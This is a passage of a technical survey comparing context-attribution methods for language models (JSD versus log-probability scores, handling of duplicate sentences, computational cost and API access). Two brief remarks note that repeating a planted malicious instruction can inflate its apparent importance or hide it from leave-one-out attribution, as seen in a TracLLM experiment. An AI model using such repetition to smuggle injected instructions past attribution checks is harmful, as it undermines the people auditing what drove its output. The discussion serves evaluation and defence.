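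A mix-up of units wouldn't explain it. Li and colleagues give the upper limit of JSD as log 2 and also describe the scores as bits. With natural logarithms the limit is 0.69 per token, which would make the maximum even lower. The length of the response doesn't explain it either, since 41.86 is nearly twice the highest score in their medical and legal examples, which have much longer responses.

The paper doesn't explain the scale. A constant factor would not change the rankings, but if the software uses a different formula, the published rankings and accuracy figures may come from a somewhat different method than the one the paper describes.

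### A comparison in translation

Sarti and colleagues, who wanted to find the words in a translation that depended on earlier sentences, made the best direct comparison of KL with measures based on the probability of the response. They used English-to-French translations, 250 of film and television dialogue and 400 handcrafted. Automatic rules marked the words that depended on context, and people marked the words in the earlier text that explained them. The earlier text determined the gender of a pronoun in some translations and the meaning of a word in others, such as whether the "bow" in "Hand me that bow" was a weapon or a ribbon.

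Besides KL, they tested two measures that use only the probability of the translated token. One is based on the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the context, which is the log-probability drop for a single token. The other is the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P_{\text{with}}}{P_{\text{with}} + P_{\text{without}}}$$

For "two" in the mosquito example, this would be 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. It increases with the log-probability drop, so both measures rank the tokens the same way.

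Both measures worked well on translations that were correct only when the model had the context. For one of the models, OpusMT Large, these made up 58% of the dialogue examples, 31% of the handcrafted pronoun examples and 10% of the word-choice examples. On the full datasets, which include many translations the model got right without the context or wrong with it, they did worse, especially on word choice. KL did as well or better. The fourth measure, the share of the total gradient that fell on the context, did badly.

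The rules had marked only pronouns and ambiguous words, so the test counted some correct detections as errors. For example, the measures detected cases where the context determined whether "you" should be the formal "vous" or the informal "tu", but the annotations didn't include these.

This is moderate evidence for using the whole distribution to decide which parts of a response depend on the context. It is weaker evidence about how to rank context sentences, because Sarti and colleagues removed all the earlier text at once. They then used gradients of either the KL divergence or the difference in the token's probability to find which context words were responsible. They describe both as the most robust choices, so the whole distribution had no clear advantage at this stage.

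### What the probability of the response leaves out

A sentence in the context can affect the probabilities of other responses without affecting the probability of the response the model gave. Suppose a model answers "two", which had a probability of 0.6, while "four" had 0.4. Removing a certain sentence leaves "two" at 0.6 but moves the other 0.4 from "four" to "six". The log-probability drop for "two" is zero, while the JSD is 0.4 bits. Zero is a reasonable score for explaining why the model wrote "two". But if the model samples its answers, two in five would be "six" instead of "four" without the sentence, which someone testing the system's reliability would want to know.

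Cífka and Liutkus chose KL divergence for this broader purpose, but their online demo also offers scores based on the probability of the actual token.

The log-probability drop can also hide opposite effects within a response. If a sentence makes one token four times more likely and another four times less likely, the drops of 2 and −2 bits cancel. JSD is never negative, so the two changes add instead of cancelling. Showing the drop for each token separately would also reveal both effects, without requiring full distributions.

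Neither measure can distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning. In one of Sarti and colleagues' examples, a model translated a sentence about multiple sclerosis into French. It wrote "la maladie" (the illness) with the preceding text and "la SEP" (the French abbreviation for multiple sclerosis) without it. Both translations are acceptable, but the shift from one to the other lowers the probability of the original words and raises the divergence, just as a switch to a different disease would. A distance that treats related words as close, such as Wasserstein distance, could in principle make this distinction, but defining the distances between words is an unsolved problem.

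When full distributions are available, it makes sense to compute both measures. The log-probability drop shows whether a sentence helped to produce the response, and JSD can reveal sentences whose effect the drop missed. If a sentence has a high JSD but a drop close to zero, checking individual tokens shows whether the probabilities of alternative tokens changed or positive and negative drops cancelled out.

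## Sentences that duplicate or depend on one another, and facts the model already knows

A user asks when a town's library opened, and the model answers "1932". If two retrieved articles both contain the sentence "The library opened in 1932", the model needs only one of them. If the context instead contains "The library opened in the same year as the town hall" and "The town hall opened in 1932", the model needs both sentences. Leave-one-out gives the two copies low scores, because removing one leaves the other in the context. A linear surrogate gives the two sentences the same scores in both cases.

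### Two copies of a fact, or two halves of one

Suppose the answer's base-2 logit is +4 when the context contains enough to answer the question and −4 when it doesn't (probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06). If two sentences each state the needed fact, deleting either one leaves the logit at +4, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. If each sentence states only half of the fact, deleting either one lowers the logit to −4, so both get a score of 8.

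A linear surrogate fitted equally to all four subsets gives each sentence the average logit with it minus the average without it:

$$w_{\text{copy}} = \frac{4 + 4}{2} - \frac{4 + (-4)}{2} = 4 \qquad w_{\text{half}} = \frac{4 + (-4)}{2} - \frac{(-4) + (-4)}{2} = 4$$

Each weight is the average of the effects of deleting the sentence from the full context and adding it to an empty one. A copy has no effect when deleted but adds 8 when it is alone, while a half subtracts 8 when deleted and adds nothing when it is alone. Shapley values, which average a sentence's effect over every order of adding the sentences, equal these weights here.

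| Score of each sentence | Two copies | Two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 8 |
| Sentence alone, compared with no context | 8 | 0 |
| Linear fit to all subsets | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 |

The surrogate's constant does differ between the two cases, at −2 for the copies and −6 for the halves. The surrogate therefore predicts a logit for the full context of 6 with the copies and 2 with the halves, when the true value is 4 in both cases. A prediction that is too high suggests that sentences overlap, and one that is too low suggests that they depend on each other. In a long context with several such groups, though, the errors could cancel.

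Reporting the first two rows of the table together, a sentence's score when deleted and its score when alone, would also distinguish duplicate sentences from sentences that depend on one another. TracLLM, the search method for long contexts, computes both but keeps only the highest of its scores for each passage, so the user can't tell which kind of passage it found. The two scores can still miss a relevant sentence. If the town hall's date appears twice and the sentence linking it to the library appears once, each copy of the date scores 0 both when deleted and when alone, like an irrelevant sentence. The linear fit does better, giving each copy a weight of 2 and the linking sentence a weight of 6.

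### More than two copies

If a sentence appears m times, deleting one copy matters only if the other m − 1 are already gone. In uniformly random subsets, this happens with probability 1/2^(m−1), so the linear weight is 8/2^(m−1). The Shapley values must add up to the total effect of 8, so each copy gets 8/m. Both formulas also hold for m different sentences that are all needed together.

| Number of sentences, m | Leave-one-out, copies | Leave-one-out, all needed | Linear weight | Shapley value |
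|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.8 |

The surrogate's advantage over leave-one-out therefore disappears quickly as a fact is repeated. A small sample makes this worse. With five copies, only one random context in 32 omits all of them, so there is a 36% chance that none of ContextCite's 32 runs omits them all. The data would then contain no evidence that the copies matter.

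Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many sentences contain the same information. Their check on held-out runs detects this failure with two copies, where the unpenalised fit is wrong by 2 on every subset. With five copies, the surrogate could pass the check because most held-out runs, like most of the runs used to fit it, would contain at least one copy.

Their Antarctica example shows that sentences don't always interact this way. The random runs fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two important sentences were present, and deleting both had roughly the sum of their separate effects. The two sentences were about different places, so they neither duplicated nor depended on each other.

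### Why a divergence doesn't help

JSD measures more of the output than the log-probability drop does, but both are zero if a second copy of the deleted sentence keeps the output the same. In the library example, deleting one of two copies gives a JSD of zero, and deleting one of two halves gives 0.68 bits.

In practice, a second copy might make the model slightly more confident. Suppose deleting one copy lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.94 to 0.90, with all the remaining probability on one other token. The log-probability drop is 0.06 bits, but JSD is only 0.004 bits. For small changes, JSD shrinks with the square of the change, so it makes a partly redundant sentence harder to notice than the log-probability drop does.

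Fitting a linear surrogate to JSD instead of the logit wouldn't separate copies (either sentence is enough) from halves (both are needed) either. With copies, the divergence from the full-context output is 0.68 bits when both sentences are deleted and zero otherwise. With halves, it is 0.68 bits when at least one is deleted and zero otherwise. Each sentence's weight is −0.34 in both cases, negative because keeping the sentence reduces the divergence. How a method treats duplicates depends much more on which deletions it makes than on what it measures after each one.

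### Whether repeated text should score zero

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that low scores for repeated text are desirable. Their method, RISE, scores part of a context by its conditional mutual information with the model's output:

$$I(C_i;\, \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

The final score for part i is the information it provides about the output T̂ once the rest of the context is known, divided by the total over all parts. If two parts are identical, neither adds information beyond the other, so both score zero.

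One of their reasons is that crediting every copy can make one repeated source look like several independent sources that agree. Another is that an attacker could make a planted instruction look more important by repeating it.

An example from Sengupta and colleagues shows a problem with the formula. A traveller asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats this, C says to turn right, and the traveller turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want A to get most of the credit and B almost none. But nothing in the formula favours A over B, and if B's advice is an exact copy of A's, both score zero. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, which contradicts their result about duplicates, because adding a copy of A's advice lowers A's score from a positive number to zero.

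Deleting one sentence at a time is also weak against attackers. In the TracLLM experiment, repeating a malicious instruction hid it from this leave-one-out method. A score of zero correctly indicates that a sentence was unnecessary, but someone looking for the source of "1932" wants to find at least one of the copies.

### Remedies for duplicates

Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before running leave-one-out. They note that retrieval often returns the same information more than once, and that duplicates cause problems for every method that approximates leave-one-out, including AttriBoT. The guarantee in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* does not solve this, because even an accurate estimate of a copy's leave-one-out effect is zero when the other copy stays in the context.

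Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder. Two sentences may share one fact but differ in others, so deleting either could remove information the answer depends on. Removing duplicates also changes the context that produced the response. If one more run shows that the response is about as likely with the cleaned context as with the original, the scores probably still apply.

Another approach is to leave the copies in the context and measure the effect of deleting them together. In the library example, this gives the pair its full effect of 8. The sketching algorithm could also estimate such effects, because it accepts any division of the context into groups, including groups of copies from different documents.

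AttriBoT itself groups sentences by paragraph, which helps less. If the copies are in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph changes nothing, and the method may discard both. If they are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores high, but AttriBoT then deletes its sentences one at a time, and each copy scores zero again. Liu and colleagues found that paragraph scores on HotpotQA closely matched summed sentence scores, which suggests that strong interactions within a paragraph were uncommon. This result doesn't cover interactions between paragraphs, which are the most likely to matter because HotpotQA questions combine facts from different documents.

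A surrogate can also include a term for each pair of sentences. For two sentences, this describes both situations exactly:

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + w_{12} v_1 v_2$$

When two sentences are copies of each other, each has a weight of 8 and the pair term is −8, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. When each sentence holds half of the information the response needs, both weights are 0 and the pair term is 8. The sign of the pair term therefore shows whether the sentences overlap or are needed together.

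Fitting such terms takes many more runs, so SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that only a few groups of sentences interact. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* cites a guarantee by Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) that such terms can be recovered if the interactions are few and randomly located. Duplicates make it less likely that only a few groups interact. In this formula, five copies of a sentence produce a non-zero term for every possible group, 31 in all, while five sentences that are all needed together require a single interaction term.

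### Chains of facts

Single deletions work best on questions that need several facts, each stated once. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Gemma2-9B had to name the home city of the grocery company whose southern division includes Tom Thumb Food & Pharmacy. One sentence in the context says that Tom Thumb belongs to the southern division of Albertsons, and another says that Albertsons is based in Boise, Idaho. The model answered Boise, and ARC-JSD ranked the sentence about Boise first (6.73) and the one about Tom Thumb second (6.14).

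We would expect these nearly equal scores if the answer needed both sentences. But after answering "Boise, Idaho", the model explained that Tom Thumb is part of Albertsons and that Albertsons is based in Boise. The ARC-JSD formula adds up the divergence over the whole response, so much of the score for the sentence about Tom Thumb could have come from the explanation. "Boise" comes before the explanation, so the JSD at that token would show whether the answer itself depended on the sentence about Tom Thumb.

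In the Ratata example, by contrast, the sentence with the singer's birth date scored far higher than the several pieces of context that connected him to the band. This resembles the library question when the context states one fact twice and the other once, and leave-one-out identifies only the fact stated once. A list of high-scoring sentences can therefore omit a step in the reasoning with no sign of the gap.

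Two high scores also don't prove that the sentences form a chain, because each might support a separate part of the response. Deleting both sentences together would help distinguish these cases. If the answer needs both, deleting the pair should lower its log-probability about as much as deleting one, whereas the drops from independent effects should roughly add up. JSD is less suitable for this test because its limit of one bit per token can make independent effects appear to overlap.

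Sentences can also depend on each other for their meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the second sentence is deleted, "He" refers to John, so the deletion changes one fact as well as removing another, and the effect on the response combines the two. Leave-one-out creates this altered text once, and one in eight random subsets keeps the first and third sentences without the second. Deleting the last two sentences together would avoid the problem, as would replacing "He" with "Charlie" beforehand.

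### Facts stored in the model

A fact that the model learned in training acts like another copy of the sentence, except that deleting text from the context cannot remove it. If the model has learned that the library opened in 1932, the logit is +4 for every subset, so leave-one-out, the linear fit and the Shapley value all give the sentence zero. The surrogate has no advantage here, because none of the subsets it is fitted to removes every copy.

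In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested how attribution scores change when a model learns some of the relevant material. They built a dataset called WMDP-Cyber++ from 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question comes with six passages, three from a corpus they later used for training and three from a corpus they held back. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance, then joined the six chosen ones in shuffled order into a single document, with their origins marked.

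The researchers tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, before and after the extra training. None of the four methods uses JSD. The training raised accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Even before training, the passages overlapped a great deal. With Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first provided 57% of the full context's accuracy gain on its own. Deleting that passage lost only 7% of the gain, so the other five passages could mostly replace it.

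The rankings changed substantially after training. Trinh and colleagues compared the old and new rankings by rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.33, so some of the new rankings were barely closer to the old ones than unrelated rankings would be. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell overall, while those from TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

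Trinh and colleagues consider the changed rankings a failure because, in their view, a passage that contributes knowledge should keep its importance when the model learns the same knowledge. This requirement is reasonable for finding supporting evidence, but not for finding causes. A model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage that states it, so a correct causal score should fall. The experiment also didn't compare these models with models trained on unrelated text, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the new knowledge and how much from training in general.

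They then tried to identify which passages came from the training corpus by counting low-scoring passages as already known and high-scoring ones as new. The best result, from TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. On the two 8B models, the AUC, which covers every possible cutoff, was also about 0.5, so a poor choice of cutoff doesn't explain the low accuracy.

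However, the choice of questions made success unlikely. For the 52% figure, Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the trained model answered correctly without any context and the original model got wrong. The trained model therefore needed none of the six passages, and deleting any of them should have had little effect on its choice of answer. The labels record where a passage came from, but the model may not have used it. The result is good evidence that these scores can't reveal what a model learned in training, but much weaker evidence that they misidentify the passages an answer depends on.

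Li and colleagues suggest that JSD scores might one day help identify text a model saw in training, though they haven't tested this. The results for AttriBoT, which approximates the effects of the same deletions, are discouraging, but only a direct test of JSD would show whether the idea works.

### What a small score means

Li and colleagues would report that "no evidence passage was used" when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. The earlier drop from 0.94 to 0.90 produced a JSD of 0.004 bits, so a one-token answer taken from a fact stated twice could get this label even though the context was its only source.

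One extra run, with the whole context deleted, can catch this mistake. When the context contains two copies of the library's opening date, deleting all of it lowers the logit from +4 to −4. This shows that the context mattered, and the next step would be to look for repeated information and delete it as a group. If the logit stays at +4, the model could have answered from memory, but it may still have taken the answer from the context. Deleting text can't distinguish these possibilities, since the answer survives either way.

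The extra run should cover the whole response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that is given a context mentioning a man's year of birth and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If a user asks only about the second sentence, the model still receives the first as part of the fixed response, so the age remains likely even with no context. Both the sentence scores and the extra run would then wrongly suggest that the context had no effect.

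Small scores are more accurately labeled "no single sentence was necessary". The difference matters when software acts on the scores. Trinh and colleagues describe a passage that correctly states that the function df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model can state this fact without the passage, the passage may score near zero, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would then remove the evidence a user needs to check the answer. They raise the same concern about SelfCite, a method that trains models to cite sources by rewarding citations whose removal changes the response. The reward for citing a correct source is small if the model can state the fact without the context or if another passage repeats it.

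## How many model calls and how much computation each method needs

Li and colleagues first compared the computation needed by ARC-JSD and ContextCite by counting model calls. ARC-JSD calls the model once for each context sentence, while ContextCite makes a fixed number of calls, which they set at 256. But each ARC-JSD call leaves out only one sentence, so it processes nearly the whole context, while a ContextCite call processes about half. For a context of 129 sentences, the two methods therefore take about the same amount of computation, although ARC-JSD makes 129 calls and ContextCite makes 256.

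### Measuring cost in full-context passes

A forward pass takes about 2P operations per token in a model with P parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Liu and colleagues use this rule to estimate how many operations leave-one-out needs, and it also applies to ContextCite. If the context has C sentences of T tokens each, and the query and response are short enough to ignore, one pass over the full context takes about 2PTC operations.

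Leave-one-out makes C runs on C − 1 sentences each, for a total of

$$2PT\,C(C-1)$$

operations, or C − 1 full-context passes. This applies to both JSD and the log-probability drop. Each also needs the probabilities from the full context, but the model can record those while it writes the response, so Liu and colleagues don't count them.

With caching, the run that deletes sentence i only has to process the C − i sentences after it. Adding these up halves the cost:

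$$\sum_{i=1}^{C} 2PT(C-i) = PT\,C(C-1)$$

ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability one half, so an average run has C/2 sentences. With n runs, the cost is

$$n \times 2PT \times \frac{C}{2} = PTnC$$

or n/2 full-context passes. Caching saves little here. Even if the runs could also reuse one another's opening sentences, 256 runs on a context of 94 sentences would save only about 7%.

The two methods take equal computation when C − 1 = n/2 without caching, and when C − 1 = n with it. Leave-one-out is cheaper for contexts shorter than this:

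| ContextCite runs | Break-even length without caching | Break-even length with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 sentences | 33 sentences |
| 256 | 129 sentences | 257 sentences |

With the 1.6-fold speedup that Liu and colleagues measured for caching, the lengths in the last column would be about 27 and 206 sentences.

Splitting the same text into twice as many pieces roughly doubles the computation leave-one-out needs, but it doesn't change the computation ContextCite needs if the number of runs stays the same. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the scientific papers in the QASPER dataset averaged 4,116 tokens in 38 paragraphs, and the HotpotQA contexts averaged 1,249 tokens in 41 sentences. Leave-one-out takes about 37 full-context passes for a paper and 40 for a HotpotQA context, although each pass over the paper takes more computation because the paper is more than three times as long.

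The formulas omit the query and response, which every run has to process. This adds more computation for ContextCite when it makes more runs. If the query and response together are as long as four context sentences, the break-even lengths without caching rise from 17 to about 20 and from 129 to about 133. The formulas also omit the part of attention's computation that grows with the square of the text's length, which is small for a few thousand tokens but can dominate in very long contexts. Including it would favour ContextCite, because a run on half the context needs only a quarter of that computation.

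### ARC-JSD on its own benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on contexts that averaged 4.8 sentences for TyDi QA, 51.1 for HotpotQA and 93.6 for MuSiQue. The costs, in full-context passes, are:

| Method | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-JSD | 3.8 | 50.1 | 92.6 |
| ARC-JSD with caching | 1.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 |
| ContextCite, 32 runs | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 128 | 128 | 128 |

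On MuSiQue, ContextCite with 256 runs makes 2.7 times as many calls as ARC-JSD but takes only about 1.4 times as much computation. Caching would raise the computation ratio to 2.8. ARC-JSD takes 5.8 times as much computation as ContextCite with 32 runs, or 2.9 times as much with caching. Which method takes less computation therefore depends on whether ContextCite uses 32 or 256 runs. Li and colleagues chose 256 to keep the surrogate's prediction error low, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues found 32 sufficient in their own experiments.

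HotpotQA gives the same pattern. ARC-JSD takes 2.6 times less computation than 256-run ContextCite and 3.1 times more than the 32-run version.

On TyDi QA, ARC-JSD needs 34 times less computation than 256 runs, but this comparison overstates its advantage because the contexts are so short. Five sentences have only 32 possible subsets, so most of the 256 runs would repeat earlier ones. Running each subset once would take as much computation as 16 full-context passes, about four times as much as ARC-JSD needs.

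The result for TyDi QA also depends on how the researchers prepared the dataset. Li and colleagues describe their contexts as entire Wikipedia articles, but these average fewer than 100 words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used whole articles, averaging 166 sentences. On these articles, leave-one-out without caching would take about 1.3 times as much computation as 256-run ContextCite and ten times as much as the 32-run version. For the longest article, with 872 sentences, it would take 54 times as much as the 32-run version.

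These comparisons assume every context has the average length. The computation leave-one-out needs grows with the square of the number of sentences, so a few long contexts can add a lot to a dataset's total. ARC-JSD's real advantage over 256 runs on MuSiQue is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 1.4.

### The published formula and the threefold speedup

The latest version of Li and colleagues' paper estimates computation instead of only counting calls. It gives the cost of ARC-JSD as 2PTC², which is nearly the same as the formula above. For ContextCite with n runs, it gives

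$$2PT \times n^2$$

This formula would be correct for n runs on a context of n sentences, but in ContextCite the number of runs doesn't determine the context length, C. Because the formula omits C, it implies that ContextCite needs as much computation for a paragraph as for a book. It also implies that doubling the number of runs quadruples the computation, when it should only double it.

Dividing the published formula by PTnC/(PT), with the same factor removed from both, shows the size of the error:

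$$\frac{2PTn^2}{PTnC} = \frac{2n}{C}$$

For 256 runs, the published formula overstates ContextCite's computation by a factor of about 5.5 on MuSiQue, 10 on HotpotQA and 107 on TyDi QA. On MuSiQue, it implies that ContextCite needs about 7.5 times as much computation as ARC-JSD, when the correct ratio is about 1.4. For 32 runs on MuSiQue, the formula understates ContextCite's computation by about a third. If Li and colleagues used this formula for their plots of accuracy against computation, those plots greatly overstate the computation ContextCite needs for 256 runs.

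The claim of an "up to 3-fold" speedup is more credible, because the first version of the paper supports it with measured seconds per example. It is also close to the calculated ratio of 2.6 for HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, a threefold speedup would be hard to explain without caching, though the 2.7-fold difference in calls could produce nearly that much if each call had a large fixed overhead.

On TyDi QA, the measured speedup is at most threefold, far below the calculated 34-fold. If the measurements included time that both methods spend on the same work, such as loading the example or writing the response, that would reduce the speedup. Batching could also reduce it, because a graphics processor can handle many short inputs together in little more time than one.

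Cohen-Wang and colleagues probably overestimate how much computation ContextCite needs. They say that attribution with 32 runs takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response. But each run processes only about half the context and scores all the response tokens at once, while generation produces them one at a time. AttriBoT's speedups allow a rough check. AttriBoT was about 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and 30 times as fast as generation, so exact leave-one-out took roughly ten times as long as generation. Exact leave-one-out needed about 40 full-context passes with a 70B model on HotpotQA. At the same speed, ContextCite's 32 runs, which equal about 16 full-context passes, would take about four times as long as generation.

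### Memory, batching and gradients

To compute JSD, a method has to keep the full-context distribution at every response token until it has compared it with the ablated ones. For a response of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 152,000 and 4 bytes per probability, this takes

$$100 \times 152{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 61 \text{ MB}$$

The log-probabilities of the response tokens take 400 bytes. An ablated run produces another 61 MB of distributions, which the method can discard after computing the JSD. Saving the distributions from all the runs on an average MuSiQue context would take about 5.7 GB and would only be useful for trying another divergence later.

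An implementation can use far more memory if it unnecessarily also computes output distributions for the context tokens. For a context of 2,000 tokens, that would add about 1.2 GB to each run. Calculating JSD adds little computation, since it involves about 15 million pairs of probabilities per run, while a 7B model needs about 28 trillion operations to process 2,000 tokens.

Memory also limits how many runs fit in one batch. With 32 ablated contexts in a batch, the distributions at the response tokens alone take about 1.9 GB. Leave-one-out and ContextCite can run all their ablations in parallel, but CAMAB can't. On hardware that can process many inputs at once, CAMAB's 40 runs may therefore take longer than a larger number of ContextCite runs. Pan and colleagues found that updating CAMAB's estimates between runs takes negligible time compared with running the model.

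Inputs in a batch usually have to be padded to the same length. Leave-one-out inputs differ in length by only about a sentence, so they need little padding. ContextCite's random subsets vary more in length. In a batch of 32 subsets of a 94-sentence context, the longest would typically have about 57 sentences, compared with an average of 47, so padding would add about a fifth to the computation. Caching the text before the deleted sentence creates larger differences for leave-one-out, because deleting the first sentence leaves 93 sentences to process and deleting the last leaves none. Batching deletions from nearby parts of the context together avoids most of this padding.

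MIRAGE computes gradients for each response token that depends on the documents, instead of running the model separately for each sentence. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so each of these tokens needs about as much as three full-context forward passes if MIRAGE starts afresh for each one. MIRAGE would need less computation than uncached ARC-JSD for responses with fewer than about 30 such tokens on an average MuSiQue context, or about 16 on HotpotQA.

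This helps explain why Qi and colleagues call MIRAGE efficient while Li and colleagues list it among the computationally intensive methods. The number of context-sensitive tokens may range from a few in a short answer to dozens in a long summary. Computing gradients also requires more memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from every layer that an ordinary forward pass can discard.

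### Scoring several statements or questions

Like ContextCite, ARC-JSD can score several statements in a response from the same runs. Its score is a sum over response tokens, so summing over one statement's tokens gives that statement's score. If the software saves one JSD value for each pair of context sentence and response token, the values for an average MuSiQue context and a 100-token response take up about 37 kilobytes. A user could then select any phrase in the response and see its scores immediately.

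CAMAB's runs are harder to reuse for individual statements because it chooses them to find the sentences that support the whole response. A sentence that matters only for one short statement may seem unimportant early on, so CAMAB might not test it enough to score it accurately for that statement. AttriBoT has a similar problem when it discards paragraphs, since a paragraph with little effect on the whole response could still contain the source of one statement.

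New questions about the same document need new runs, but caching can reduce the computation. Li and colleagues and Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the context before the question in their prompts, so the keys and values for an ablated context don't depend on the question. Someone who expects many questions about one document could save these keys and values for every ablation and process only the new question and response each time, although this would take a lot of memory.

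### What a commercial service has to return

Anyone running an open model can read every probability it computes, but a company that offers a model through an API decides which probabilities to return. Pan and colleagues note that many commercial APIs, including those of OpenAI and Together, provide token log-probabilities, but some provide none. Those that do commonly return them for only a few of the most likely tokens at each position, and the limits vary between providers and models.

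Leave-one-out, ContextCite and CAMAB need only the log-probability of each response token. Pan and colleagues say that ContextCite's official software uses the model's full logits, but the method doesn't need them, because one can compute the logit from the response's log-probability.

However, the log-probabilities have to be for the original response, and an API that reports them only for newly generated text may return different text after a deletion. If the API lets the user supply the beginning of a response, the user can request one token at a time and look for the original token in the list of likely ones. For a 100-token response, this multiplies the number of calls by 100, to 3,200 for ContextCite with 32 runs and about 9,400 for leave-one-out on MuSiQue. If the original token isn't in the list, the user knows only that its probability is lower than those listed. This is most likely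 to happen after the deletions that matter most.

Pan and colleagues ran their experiments through commercial APIs, but they used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their results show that CAMAB works with the numbers these APIs return for open models, but they don't show that every closed model provides the same access.

JSD needs the full distributions. At 61 MB per run, sending them for every deletion in an average MuSiQue context would mean transferring about 5.7 GB for a single response. With only the most likely tokens, one can still calculate a range for the JSD at each position. Suppose the API lists two tokens:

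| Token | Full context | Sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "four" | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| All others together | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Treating all the unlisted tokens as one gives a JSD of 0.15 bits. The true value can't be lower, because combining tokens can only hide differences between the distributions. It is highest if the two runs share no unlisted tokens. Those tokens then contribute half their combined probability, or 0.07 bits, which added to the 0.14 bits from "two" and "four" gives an upper limit of 0.21 bits.

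A range this narrow may be enough to identify the most influential sentence, but it is less useful for small scores. If the unlisted tokens have a total probability of 2% in both runs at every position, they could contribute up to 0.02 bits per token, or 2 bits over a 100-token response. Li and colleagues' threshold for a "low-evidence" answer is 0.02 bits for the whole response, so we couldn't tell from these lists whether an answer falls below it.

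If an API returns only text, TokenSHAP and some versions of MExGen still work, but they take longer than methods that score a fixed response because the model has to generate a new response after each ablation. An open model could also replace the closed one, though the scores would then describe the open model.

The price of API calls generally depends on the amount of text sent, so it is tied more closely to computation than to the number of calls. For an average MuSiQue context of 1,754 words, leave-one-out sends about 162,000 words, while ContextCite sends about 224,000 with 256 runs and 28,000 with 32 runs. These totals exclude the query and response.

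### Calls, computation and access compared

One full-context pass takes 2PTC operations. The table leaves out the original run that produced the response. The computation figures for ContextCite and CAMAB assume that runs keep about half the context.

| Method | Model calls | Full-context passes | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out log-probability drop | C | C − 1, or half that with caching | Log-probabilities of the original response tokens; caching also needs control over how the model runs |
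| ARC-JSD | C | C − 1, or half that with caching | Full output distributions; a list of likely tokens gives only a range |
| AttriBoT | Depends on the shortcuts used | Far fewer than exact leave-one-out when it combines them | Control over the original model, or a smaller model that can replace it |
| ContextCite | n, all in parallel if hardware allows | n/2 | Log-probability of the original response |
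| CAMAB | n, one after another | About n/2 | Log-probabilities of the original response tokens |
| MIRAGE | One without the documents, plus gradients for each context-sensitive token | About 3 per context-sensitive token | Model weights and gradients |
| AT2 | None per response, after 64,000 training runs | Less than half the time of one pass, after training | Attention weights |
| Leave-one-out with text similarity | C, each writing a new response | C − 1, plus the cost of writing the responses | Text only |

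## Which method finds the right sentences

Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD ranks a gold sentence first about 11 percentage points more often than ContextCite does with 256 runs. In other tests, ContextCite or AttriBoT does better. The results differ partly because the tests measure accuracy in different ways, and each measure suits some methods better than others.

### Three measures of accuracy

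**Agreement with gold sentences** measures how highly a method ranks the sentences that people marked as supporting the correct answer. The simplest version, top-1 accuracy, is the share of questions for which the top-ranked sentence is a gold one. This favours methods that look for supporting text, such as TokenShapley, which gives credit only for matching words. A method that looks for the sentences that caused the response is penalised whenever it picks one that the model relied on but the annotators didn't mark.

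**The top-k log-probability drop** is the fall in the response's log-probability after deleting the k highest-ranked sentences together. When k is 1, no method can score higher than exact leave-one-out, because it measures the drop for every single deletion and picks the largest. ARC-JSD makes the same deletions but ranks sentences by JSD, so it can only match that score if the sentence with the highest JSD also has the largest drop.

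With a larger k, leave-one-out has no such guarantee. Suppose a context contains two copies of the sentence an answer depends on, plus two other sentences that each cause a drop of 1 bit when deleted. Leave-one-out would delete the other two, for a drop of about 2 bits, even if deleting both copies would cause a drop of 8 bits.

**The linear datamodeling score (LDS)** tests predictions about random ablations. The tester adds up the scores of the sentences left after each ablation, then checks whether higher totals go with more probable responses. In the museum example, the weights were 7 for the opening date, 6 for the designer and 0 for the café. They correctly predict that the response is most probable with all three sentences, then with the date alone, the designer alone and the café alone. An LDS of 1 means the predicted and observed orders match exactly.

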